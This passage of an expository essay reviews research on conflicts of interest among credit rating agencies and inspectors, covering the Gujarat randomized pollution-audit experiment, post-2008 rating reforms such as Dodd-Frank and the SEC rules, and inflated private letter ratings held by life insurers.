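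Moody's had been the stricter agency, and it might have relaxed its standards to correct for excessive caution. If so, the more generous ratings should have predicted defaults at least as well as the old ones. In the published version of their study, Kedia and colleagues report little evidence that the higher ratings were more informative. They also found a similar shift in Moody's ratings of structured products. Bonsall's explanation doesn't fit the change at Moody's, because the listing gave issuers no new reason to share information with the agency.

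The listing coincided with changes in management, so the study cannot establish whether shareholders or particular executives caused the shift. It shows that the strength of the conflict can vary a great deal under the same issuer-pays model. Moody's had charged issuers for thirty years before the listing while keeping a reputation for being hard on them.

### Agencies that sell advice to the companies they rate

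Besides ratings, agencies and their affiliates sell companies services such as risk-management advice, and the amount a company buys can vary from year to year. Since 2010, Indian regulators have required agencies to name the rated companies that buy other services from them. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) uses these disclosures to study 7,083 companies from 2010 to 2015. Three of the five agencies in the sample, including affiliates of S&P and Moody's, sold such services.

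Companies that bought advice had ratings about three notches better than other companies in their industry. Most of that gap arose because stronger companies were more likely to buy advice, not because of favoritism. Baghai and Becker therefore compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. An agency that sold advice to a company rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that did not. The difference was larger when the company paid more.

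This test removes the effect of anything about the company that all the agencies could see, though it does not follow a change over time. The agency selling advice may still have learned something favorable about the company, or the advice may have made the company safer. In either case, companies that bought the advice should have defaulted no more often than others with the same rating. But their default rate over the following year was about 1 percentage point higher, in a sample where the average was 3.8 percent, so better information does not explain their better ratings.

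The gap was about one notch for companies with split ratings when another agency had rated them just below AA- or BBB-. Indian regulations and contracts use both grades as cutoffs, so a small improvement there is worth a lot. Baghai and Becker treat this result with caution because they selected these companies partly by their ratings, which can exaggerate a gap.

Baghai and Becker do not claim that agencies sold ratings. The rating analysts could have been honest, because a company might have learned from its advisers how to satisfy the agency's model. The agencies provided advice through separate subsidiaries, with internal barriers meant to keep commercial relationships from influencing the analysts. Either way, this separation was not enough to prevent the bias.

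### Fitch takes a third of the market

Before and after the financial crisis, politicians and investors called for more competition among rating agencies. Competition had already increased in the corporate bond market. Fitch merged with the European agency IBCA in 1997 and bought two smaller rivals in 2000. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

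Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. In real estate, its share rose from an average of 17 percent in 1995–2000 to 42 percent in 2001–2006. Among airlines, shipping lines, truckers and pipelines, it rose only from 12 to 15 percent. Becker and Milbourn used this variation to test whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings more where Fitch became a more serious rival. They controlled for permanent differences between industries and for events in each year that affected every industry.

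Ratings from the older agencies rose where Fitch's share rose. A 14-percentage-point increase in its share was associated with a one-notch upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine in a stricter analysis that followed the same companies over time. The effect was larger for heavily indebted companies, which care more about their ratings.

The ratings also became less informative. When Fitch's share in an industry was low, companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings. When its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. The link between a bond's rating and the interest investors demanded weakened by about a third. These figures suggest that the ratings became worse at ranking companies by risk. Raising every company's rating by the same amount would have preserved the ranking, and investors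 could have adjusted for it.

Becker and Milbourn favor an explanation based on reputation. An agency has less reason to protect its good name when a rival will take some of its future business anyway. The catering model of Bolton and colleagues follows the same logic. Shopping is a less likely explanation, because Moody's and S&P had a policy of rating essentially all publicly issued US corporate bonds, whether or not the issuer paid.

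Fitch may have put pressure on its rivals by being more generous. When Fitch was expanding into rating municipal bonds, competitors alleged that it was winning business by rating bonds slightly too high, according to InvestmentNews' *To elbow two aside, Fitch IBCA tries harder*. Fitch denied this and said it worked harder to find value. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's corporate ratings were 0.2 notches higher than the other agencies' ratings of the same bonds, but this does not show who was right.

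The study's main weakness is that Fitch's growth was not randomly assigned across industries. If Fitch grew fastest in industries that were becoming safer, ratings there would have risen even if standards had not fallen. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch's share followed profits, borrowing or the number of ratings issued in an industry. They also replaced Fitch's actual share with a forecast based only on its position in 1995, which later events could not have influenced.

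Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, considered these checks insufficient. They also accounted for unobserved features of an industry that might affect both its ratings and Fitch's market share there. The relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings then disappeared. They conclude that competition did not inflate ratings.

This casts doubt on the claim that competition inflated corporate ratings. A null result for the level of ratings does not by itself explain why ratings predicted defaults less well where Fitch was strong, but the same unobserved features might also have affected how well ratings predicted defaults. Some evidence from outside the United States supports Becker and Milbourn. A study of companies in many countries by Hung, Wang and colleagues, described in HKUST (2023), found that global agencies issued more inflated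 ratings after their market power declined.

Competition has also improved ratings in at least one market. For a long time, insurance companies had only one main rating agency, A.M. Best. Research by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which Becker and Milbourn cite, found that the content of ratings improved when S&P entered. A new agency may add more when there has been only one than when two strong agencies already rate nearly everything. Becker and Milbourn also cite research that found good effects from competition among stock analysts. Investors indirectly pay those analysts, and errors in short-term forecasts show up quickly, whereas a bond may not mature for twenty years.

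### A competitor that investors paid

Egan-Jones charged investors during the period that researchers studied, so an issuer could not threaten to take its fee from S&P to Egan-Jones, as it could with Fitch. But Egan-Jones could still compete with S&P by publishing a lower rating that made S&P look slow or lenient.

Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk. According to the CFA Institute's 2014 digest of the study, the market also reacted more strongly to S&P's rating changes, which suggests that they gave investors more information than before.

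The catering model helps explain why the two entrants could have had opposite effects. Competition from Fitch left Moody's and S&P with less future profit to lose if they were caught inflating a rating. Egan-Jones took little business from S&P but made investors more likely to notice an inflated rating. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James, 2019) found that investors demanded higher yields on corporate bonds when the issuer-paid rating was more favorable than the investor-paid one. A generous rating from S&P was therefore worth less to an issuer if Egan-Jones gave a lower one.

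Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have chosen those whose risks were changing or attracting attention. S&P might have watched such companies more closely anyway. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness of issuer-paid vs. investor-paid ratings* attributes improvements at the issuer-paid agencies to another possible cause, the threat of tighter regulation. A general threat would not by itself explain why S&P improved on a particular company just after Egan-Jones began to cover it, but it could account for part of the improvement if Egan-Jones expanded its coverage while regulators were putting pressure on S&P.

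Investors can also bias ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher yields. Some investors want high yields but must hold extra capital against bonds with low ratings, so a generous rating on a high-yield bond helps them too. This fits Pagano and Volpin's argument that regulations can make buyers want inflated ratings. An investor-paid agency may therefore be a useful check on issuer-paid agencies but not reliable enough to replace them.

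### From corporate bonds to CDOs

Most of these studies cover corporate bonds, and the average rating shifts they found were smaller than one notch, far less than the downgrades of subprime securities in the crisis. The studies show that payment and ownership can influence ratings, but their estimates cannot be applied to mortgage securities and CDOs.

The pressure on the agencies was probably stronger for CDOs. A company that sells bonds publishes accounts, so an agency can rate it without its cooperation. If the company refuses to pay Moody's, it may still get a Moody's rating it dislikes. Investors can also check a corporate rating against the public accounts. A bank that put together a CDO could stop an agency from rating the deal by withholding its details. Kedia and colleagues reasoned that if Moody's had loosened its standards even for corporate bonds, where it had less room to do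 so, the effect on structured products was likely to be larger.

The effect of competition is harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn point out that Fitch already had a substantial presence in structured products early on, so there was no comparable period of growth to study. It is also unclear how much an issuer-paid agency gained from inside information about CDOs. A corporate issuer might tell an agency its plans as part of a long relationship, but for a CDO the essential information was data on the underlying loans and bonds. A regulator could order the bank to give that data to every agency, whoever paid for the ratings.

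These cases also only partly separate the effect of issuers paying an agency from the effect of issuers choosing it. S&P's switch changed who paid, and Fitch's growth gave issuers more agencies to choose from. In no case did issuers keep paying while someone else chose the agency, so these cases cannot show how much bias would remain under that arrangement.

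## Experiments that changed who chooses and pays the inspector

None of the changes in the ratings market happened at random, so other causes may explain part of what followed. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning the new arrangement at random. The best evidence of this kind comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared plants that hired their own auditors with plants that had to accept an auditor picked at random.

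### Auditors hired by the plants they inspected

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The court then required heavily polluting plants to have outside audits, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from a nonprofit that helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board was supposed to act on the results. It regulates about 20,000 plants and had too few staff to inspect them all.

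Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the board. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, a team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

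These safeguards did little. Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Proper testing at a textile plant cost about $800, but plants that chose their own auditors paid an average of about $480, and some could get a report for $200 to $300. At those prices, some auditors could not have been taking all the required readings. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked the court to scrap the audits because the board wasn't following up on them.

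### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that met the criteria for an audit by a private firm. Most were textile factories, and none had more than about $2 million invested. A random draw put 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it. The auditor received a flat fee of $900 from a central pool, enough to pay for proper testing and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not where the next one would be.

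In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter earned $800, and the least accurate quarter earned $700. The average fee was still $900.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the plants still under the old rules, without warning their auditors. This let Duflo and colleagues compare the auditors' reports with a separate measurement in both groups.

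### Readings just below the legal limit

The legal limit for particles in smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors working under the old rules reported that 93 percent of plants met it, and that 73 percent of all plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. This clustering could have been innocent if plants had spent just enough on filters to comply, or if the government had set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet.

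The back-checks ruled out both explanations. They found only 19 percent of the plants in that band and 59 percent over the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so the reports misled the board about clean plants as well as dirty ones. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring, even at a plant that would have passed easily.

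The table compares the two groups at the end of the second year. The figures for all pollutants are approximate because they come from the study's regression estimates.

| | Plant chose its auditor | Auditor assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
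| All pollutant readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutant readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |

Under the old rules, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the back-checks. Under the new rules, the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80 percent smaller. Auditors chosen by the plants reported about 35 violations for every 100 that the back-checks found, while assigned auditors reported about 86. Assigned auditors still reported far too many particle readings just below the limit, so the new rules did not end false reporting.

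Better auditors might have volunteered for the new system, which would make the rules look more effective than they were. Duflo and colleagues could check for this because 15 of the 34 audit firms working in the second year had plants in both groups. Comparing each firm only with itself, they found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. A difference in methods cannot explain this gap, because the same firm, using standard procedures, reported different results under different rules. A smaller comparison of the same firms' readings with back-checks points in the same direction but is too imprecise to be conclusive.

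### Cleaner water, but few more plants within the limit

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports this as a 28 percent fall in air and water pollutants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings nearly halves the estimated effect, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were real.

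Water pollution as a whole fell by 0.3 standard deviations, but the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. One example is biochemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of how much oxygen wastewater removes from a river. It averaged 191 milligrams per liter among plants that discharged without further treatment, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.3 standard deviations would bring that average down to about 130, still more than four times the limit.

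The worst polluters made nearly all the reductions, and the board's penalties probably explain why. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 percent of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70 percent when the reading was more than ten times the limit. An honest report was therefore unlikely to bring these penalties on a moderately dirty plant.

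Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions, including one about how much harm the pollution did.

### Which of the changes mattered

The random draw shows that the four changes together caused more accurate reporting, but not how much each contributed. With only 473 plants, the researchers could not test every change separately. Because they took away the plants' power to choose the auditor together with their power to pay it, the experiment, like the ratings studies, cannot separate the effect of choosing an inspector from the effect of paying one.

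Pay for accuracy is a partial exception because it began a year later. Assigned auditors already reported higher pollution than other auditors in the first year, so the rest of the package had an effect without it. When accuracy pay started, the assigned auditors' reported readings rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while readings under the old rules stayed flat. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random, and something else could have changed at the start of the year.

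There is weaker evidence that back-checks had an effect of their own. Auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after one of their plants had a surprise back-check, presumably because they realized it could happen again.

A higher fee alone probably would not have made auditors report honestly. An auditor who had invented readings under the old rules and took real ones under the new rules received about $420 more per audit but spent about $520 more on travel and testing. Without back-checks, the auditor could have kept the extra money and continued inventing readings. But the higher fee may have made back-checks more effective, since an auditor with well-paid work has more to lose by being dropped.

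Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, the rewards of a reputation for leniency would work against the back-checks. If auditors got a fixed fee but nobody checked their work, a plant could bribe its auditor. Random assignment would also fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of testing. This is sensible reasoning rather than an experimental result, but the catering models support a similar conclusion about upfront fees.

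The blog gulzar05 (2015) questioned whether anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than auditors hired by the firms they audit. It called the old system a "disingenuous" baseline and pointed out that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random to small public works, such as school buildings. The direction of the result was predictable, but its size and the plants' response were not. The blog also credited the study with creating the momentum to overcome resistance inside the board.

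### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but they needed the court's permission, which came only in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants have paid a fixed price for the audit. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reproduces an April 2020 notice in which the board still planned to assign auditors at random for the coming year.

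As of 2019, according to 3ie, the board had not introduced on-site back-checks, an essential part of the experiment, and officials reviewed the audit reports themselves. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors may have influenced it.

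The statewide system therefore may not have cut false reports by 80 percent, as the full package did. Plants still pay for their audits but cannot choose the auditor, so the system could help show how much bias payment alone causes. However, without on-site back-checks, there is no routine way to find out how accurate its audits are.

Pollution boards in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on versions of the Gujarat system but changed nothing. Neither state had a system of outside auditors to reform, and the law required plants only to certify their own compliance.

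In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules on environmental auditors. One rule requires random assignment, but another lists audits commissioned by a project's owner among an auditor's duties, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can hire these auditors to check their own compliance. The old conflict of interest could return if regulators come to rely on audits that companies commission.

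### Applying the method to credit ratings

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because someone could take a second sample from the same pipe a few days later. A AAA rating is a forecast, and the bond's survival is weak evidence that the forecast was sound. A back-checker could still rerun the agency's model and look for unexplained departures from it. This check would have exposed the 12 percentage points that S&P added to the AAA share of the average CDO. But a back-checker who used the same housing forecast as S&P would have repeated its mistake.

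Gujarat's audit market was also very different from the credit rating market. It had a few dozen small firms doing short, standardized visits, rather than three large companies with reputations built over decades. Duflo and colleagues note that a concentrated market can give inspectors a stronger reason to do good work even when their clients hire them, but add that recent American experience suggests this is not enough without regulatory oversight. They also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when learning a client's business takes time, which is relevant to plans for assigning rating agencies.

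The experiment lasted only two years, so it could not show whether plants and auditors would eventually find ways around the rules. Duflo and colleagues mention that back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors they were supposed to check.

### Laboratory studies of auditors and their clients

Laboratory experiments can change one part of an arrangement at a time. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, varied who could hire and fire the auditor. They could directly measure how often auditors gave up their independence, which outsiders can rarely do with real audits. Auditors gave it up less often when investors, rather than managers, had the power to hire and fire them.

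This supports the idea that the choice of inspector matters in itself. But the investors in the experiment had no capital rules to satisfy, unlike the banks that had their own reasons to want AAA ratings.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people who work for one side know that they are biased. Participants valued a company that was for sale, some as the buyer's auditor and others as the seller's. Their public valuations favored their own side. They then gave private estimates, with a clear incentive to be objective. These estimates were still biased in the same direction, which suggests that the participants believed them.

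One explanation is that self-interest affects judgment quickly and outside awareness, while professional duty takes deliberate thought. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the gradual version of this process "moral seduction" and argues that professionals often don't realize how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. A short role-play cannot show how strong the effect is in a rating agency, where training and committee review might weaken it and years of work with the same banks might strengthen it.

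Some psychologists have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Duflo and colleagues present the Gujarat experiment as a test of whether better incentives can overcome such ties, and in Gujarat the incentives largely did. But many of the auditors there were inventing numbers, so they could become accurate simply by taking the measurements. Rating analysts who have persuaded themselves that a lenient assumption is right, as Hill believes many did, already report what they believe, so a bonus for accuracy might not change their minds. Assigning the agency independently might work better because its analysts would not start out working for the bank, although they could still adopt the bank's view of the deal after weeks of negotiation.

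## Reforms since 2008 and their measured effects

After the crisis, legislators and regulators tried many of the remedies economists had modeled. They changed when agencies got paid, opened deal data to rival agencies, made agencies easier to sue and removed ratings from many regulations. The US Senate also voted for a board that would assign agencies to deals, much as the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors to factories, but the board was never created. Issuers still choose and pay the large agencies. In one fast-growing part of the market, the buyer of the debt often pays instead, and recent evidence suggests agencies inflate those ratings too.

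### Payment for the first review

In June 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached agreements with Moody's, S&P and Fitch that he presented as fundamental reform, according to Mondo Visione's *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements* (2008). The agreements required banks to pay for an agency's initial review of a loan pool whether or not they then hired the agency, according to *Agencies agree fee reform*, a report in Risk. An agency that lost a deal by being strict would still be paid for that review. The agencies also promised to disclose information about the deals they reviewed, which could help investors spot a bank that had consulted an agency and then dropped it.

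Under the agreements, the bank still chose who rated each deal, so a strict agency could still lose the bank's next one. The agreements also came too late to be much of a test, because hardly anyone sold new subprime securities while they were in force. They covered only securities backed by non-prime home loans and ran for 42 months, according to Legal Newsline's *Credit rating agencies, Cuomo come to understanding*, so they ended around the end of 2011.

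### The board that would have assigned agencies

In 2010, Senator Al Franken proposed a more radical change in an amendment to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform law after the crisis. It would have created a board, made up mostly of investors, to choose the agency that gave each new structured security its first rating. The issuer would still have paid for that rating and could have bought more from agencies it chose. The amendment would have separated paying an evaluator from choosing one, which none of the changes in the corporate bond market did.

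The Senate passed the amendment, but negotiators from the two houses replaced it with a study. The final law required the SEC to set up an assignment system only as it judged "necessary or appropriate" after finishing the study, so the SEC could decline by doing nothing. Its staff reported on December 18, 2012. Orrick, a law firm, summarizes the three options the staff considered: an assignment system, changes to an existing rule that gave other rating agencies access to deal data, and other ways of paying for ratings. The staff suggested a roundtable for supporters and critics to discuss them. The Center for Financial Stability's *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* notes that the study made no definitive recommendation. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 but never proposed an assignment rule.

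The agencies had argued that a guaranteed supply of work would give them less reason to improve, and that investors might mistake an officially assigned rating for a government endorsement. The first objection is serious because a board would have had trouble telling good agencies from bad ones. Suppose one agency's AAA bonds each have a 0.1 percent chance of default and another's have a 0.3 percent chance. If each agency rates 500 bonds, the expected number of defaults is 0.5 for the first and 1.5 for the second. Even if the defaults are independent, the worse agency has a 22 percent chance of no defaults, while the better one has a 39 percent chance of at least one. A board that rewarded good records would therefore often reward luck. Back-checks of the agencies' models could have avoided this problem, but they would have required a large, expert staff.

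### Deal data for agencies that nobody hired

The SEC did adopt a milder remedy, an expanded version of Rule 17g-5 that took effect in June 2010. A bank arranging a structured product must post the information it gives its hired agency to a password-protected website that other recognized agencies can access. An agency that the bank rejected can then publish its own rating, so the hired agency risks public contradiction if it is lenient. Egan-Jones seems to have put this kind of pressure on S&P in corporate bonds.

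The rule stopped banks from blocking outside opinions by withholding loan data, but few agencies used it to publish ratings, because it provided no fee and rating a structured product takes weeks of work. An agency that opened the files on ten or more deals in a year also had to promise to rate at least a tenth of them, which discouraged browsing. Some agencies instead published critical comments on deals that others had rated, which costs less than a full rating but doesn't commit the critic to a grade. A small agency that hopes to win business from a bank also has a reason not to embarrass it.

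### Lawsuits and lower ratings

Congress also tried to make ratings more accurate by exposing the agencies to more lawsuits. According to *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, 2014), Dodd-Frank significantly increased the agencies' liability. The act let investors sue an agency that had recklessly failed to investigate a security, and it removed the agencies' exemption from liability for misstatements in registration documents.

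The agencies responded to the second change, the removal of the exemption, by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings in those documents. SEC rules required sellers of asset-backed securities to disclose the ratings in the same documents, so new public deals could not go ahead. Within days, SEC staff announced that they would not enforce the disclosure requirement, which allowed deals to proceed without the ratings in the documents.

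Dimitrov and colleagues compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Dodd-Frank Act. Ratings fell, but the researchers found no evidence that they became more accurate or informative. Agencies gave more false warnings, meaning low ratings for companies that did not default, and investors learned less from downgrades than before.

A law that corrected inflated ratings would lower them, and some extra false warnings might be acceptable if agencies also caught more defaults. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 companies will default within a year, and an agency gives junk ratings to 300 companies, including nine of the ten. If it becomes stricter and gives junk ratings to 50 more, it might catch the tenth. If all 50 are sound, investors learn only to take junk ratings less seriously. The findings look more like the second case.

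Dimitrov and colleagues explain this with a model by Morris, in which an adviser who fears looking biased slants its advice the other way. An agency suspected of favoring issuers can protect its reputation by giving a low rating even when its evidence supports a higher one. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch had little business and Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect. This pattern helps rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that ratings fell everywhere because the economy was weak. However, the study covers corporate bonds, while the worst rating failures had been in structured products.

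The stricter ratings hurt some borrowers. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, compared low-rated companies with similar unrated ones. After the Dodd-Frank Act passed, the rated companies cut borrowing and investment more than the unrated ones did, apparently because they feared a further downgrade.

### Taking ratings out of regulations

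Dodd-Frank also addressed the rules that had made ratings valuable regardless of their accuracy. Section 939A required every federal agency to remove references to ratings from its regulations and substitute another standard of creditworthiness, as UNSW's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings* describes.

Dodd-Frank seems to have changed how companies bought ratings. Many rules had used the middle of three ratings, so a company that S&P rated investment grade and Moody's rated junk could pay Fitch for a third rating that would decide how those rules classified it. *The Game Changer* finds that after Dodd-Frank, companies near that boundary were less likely to seek a third rating, and that third ratings had much less effect on the interest investors demanded. Some of the earlier demand for third ratings evidently came from the regulations and not from investors who wanted more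 information.

Section 939A did not bind the states, which regulate insurance companies. Their coordinating body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), had already hired the asset managers PIMCO and BlackRock in 2009 and 2010 to estimate losses on the mortgage securities that insurers held. It used these estimates instead of ratings to set capital requirements. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, found that the estimates predicted losses better than ratings did, which is rare evidence on evaluators chosen and paid by a regulator. But the new system also greatly reduced the capital that insurers had to hold, partly because it took account of how far they had already written down the bonds. For most other bonds, state regulators continued to rely on ratings.

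### Supervision and rotation in Europe

The European Union had barely regulated rating agencies before the crisis. A 2009 law required them to register and barred them from advising the companies they rated. If that ban also covered the agencies' affiliates, it would have ruled out the arrangement that Baghai and Becker studied in India. In 2011 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) took over supervision of the agencies.

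European rules adopted in 2013 went further, requiring issuers of structured products to get ratings from two agencies and to consider hiring a small one. Issuers also generally had to change agencies after four years, but only for re-securitizations, which are deals built from other securitized debt, as many CDOs were.

The rotation rule limited how much future business an agency could hope to win by pleasing an issuer. But the issuer still chose the replacement, and the rule covered few deals because the market for re-securitizations had nearly vanished. The requirement for two ratings is meant to reduce ratings shopping, but the record before 2008 is discouraging because CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than others.

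### Competition for business after the reforms

In July 2011, S&P found a problem in its method and withdrew its preliminary ratings on a $1.5 billion commercial mortgage deal from Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, which had already lined up buyers. Banks then stopped hiring S&P to rate most new commercial mortgage securities. Baghai and Becker's *Reputations and credit ratings* (2020) compares S&P's later ratings in this market with those of its rivals. Under the new rules, S&P became more generous than its rivals after banks stopped hiring it, and it recovered part of the lost business.

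This is close to what the catering model predicts for an agency with little future profit to protect. It also undermines the idea that a damaged reputation forces an agency to be strict, since S&P seems to have won customers back by being lenient with the issuers who hired it. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $77 million to the SEC and two states over its ratings of commercial mortgage securities, and not to rate the main type for a year. The SEC charged, among other things, that S&P had used a looser method than the one it described to investors.

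New agencies did not fix the problem either. Flynn and Ghent (2018), in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, studied smaller agencies that began rating structured products after the crisis. These entrants gave higher ratings than the established agencies, which became more generous where the entrants gained market share. This happened when the established agencies' reputations were at their lowest, which should have been an ideal time for entrants to compete on accuracy.

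The SEC gained new powers to regulate the agencies' internal conduct. It proposed most of its remaining Dodd-Frank rules in May 2011 and adopted them in August 2014, according to the SEC's *Credit Rating Agencies*. One rule bars people who sell an agency's services from taking part in its ratings. S&P paid $20 million in 2022 to settle SEC charges over a 2017 mortgage deal, in which its commercial staff had pressed analysts to stick to favorable early feedback that contained a calculation error. The case shows that commercial pressure on analysts continued after the reforms, but that the SEC could now enforce a rule against it.

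The SEC must also examine the agencies every year and publish its main findings (SEC, *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*). In 2013, it reported that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods, according to Carrier Management (2013). Four smaller agencies had failed to separate analysts from the business side, and every large agency had kept inadequate records of rating decisions. The SEC did not name the agencies, so investors could not use the findings to choose between them.

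Market shares have moved slowly. Carrier Management reports that the larger agencies' share of outstanding ratings fell from 98.8 percent at the end of 2007 to 96.5 percent at the end of 2012. In the early 2020s, S&P still had about 50 percent and Moody's about 32 percent. Open Banker argues that counting ratings makes the industry look more competitive than it is, because an agency that rates hundreds of bonds from one company gets as much weight as one that rates hundreds of companies. The SEC (2025) also reports shares of newly issued mortgage and other asset-backed securities, which better show which agencies are winning business in those markets. Neither measure covers the private ratings that have become the main source of concern.

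### Private ratings for insurance companies

A life insurer must hold capital against each bond it owns, and more capital if the bond's rating is lower. Insurers have been buying private credit, which consists mostly of loans that investment firms arrange outside the banks and the public bond markets. These loans often have no public rating, and a loan with no rating at all gets the worst treatment under the capital rules. An insurer can avoid that treatment by using a private letter rating, which an agency shows only to the issuer or a few other parties. *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), published by SFA, a structured finance trade association, says these ratings have become critical for calculating insurers' capital.

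*Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Drexler and Polacek (2026), reports that life insurers' holdings of privately rated debt grew tenfold after 2017 and reached $478 billion in 2025, about 8 percent of the assets that back their ordinary policies. Insurers say they use private ratings for confidentiality. Drexler and Polacek tested another explanation, that private ratings help insurers hold less capital.

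Until 2021 the NAIC sorted bonds into six broad categories, and an insurer needed no more capital for a bond rated A- than for one rated AAA. The finer scale it proposed in 2017 raised the requirement much more for some insurers than for others. The insurers facing larger increases bought more privately rated debt, and among large insurers the difference appeared as early as 2018, three years before the new charges took effect. This suggests that confidentiality was not the main motive for using private ratings, since it should have led both groups to use them about equally.

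Drexler and Polacek then compared about 10,000 privately rated securities with about 76,000 publicly rated ones that insurers bought between 2020 and 2025. They counted a bond as defaulted once it fell into the NAIC's lowest category. The table gives yearly default rates for bonds bought through 2024.

| Rating when the insurer bought the bond | Private rating | Public rating |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 0.43% | 0.09% |
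| Below investment grade | 0.80% | 0.87% |

Privately rated investment-grade bonds defaulted more than four times as often as publicly rated ones. After adjusting for the exact rating and other bond features, Drexler and Polacek estimate that private ratings were about one notch too high overall and about three among the safer bonds. Only 64 privately rated bonds defaulted, so these estimates could change substantially as more results come in. The definition of default may also make private ratings look more accurate than they are, because a lenient agency could be slow to move a bond it rated into the lowest category.

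The insurers appear to have priced the risk correctly. They received about 1.26 percentage points more interest on privately rated bonds than on comparable public ones, and once Drexler and Polacek adjusted for the interest rate, the difference in defaults almost disappeared. Part of the extra interest was compensation for holding bonds that are hard to sell, a risk that ratings are not supposed to measure, so treating all of it as a sign of inflated ratings would exaggerate the problem.

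Drexler and Polacek report that investors paid for the private ratings in this sample, and note that earlier research had found investor-paid ratings more conservative than issuer-paid ones. But these investors, as issuers usually do, wanted a high rating because someone else would rely on it. The regulator uses the rating to set how much capital the investor must hold, and policyholders depend on that capital if investments fail. Pagano and Volpin had warned that regulation can make buyers welcome inflated ratings, and private letter ratings are the clearest case so far. Having the buyer pay instead of the seller helps only if the buyer wants an accurate rating.

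### The regulators' own comparison

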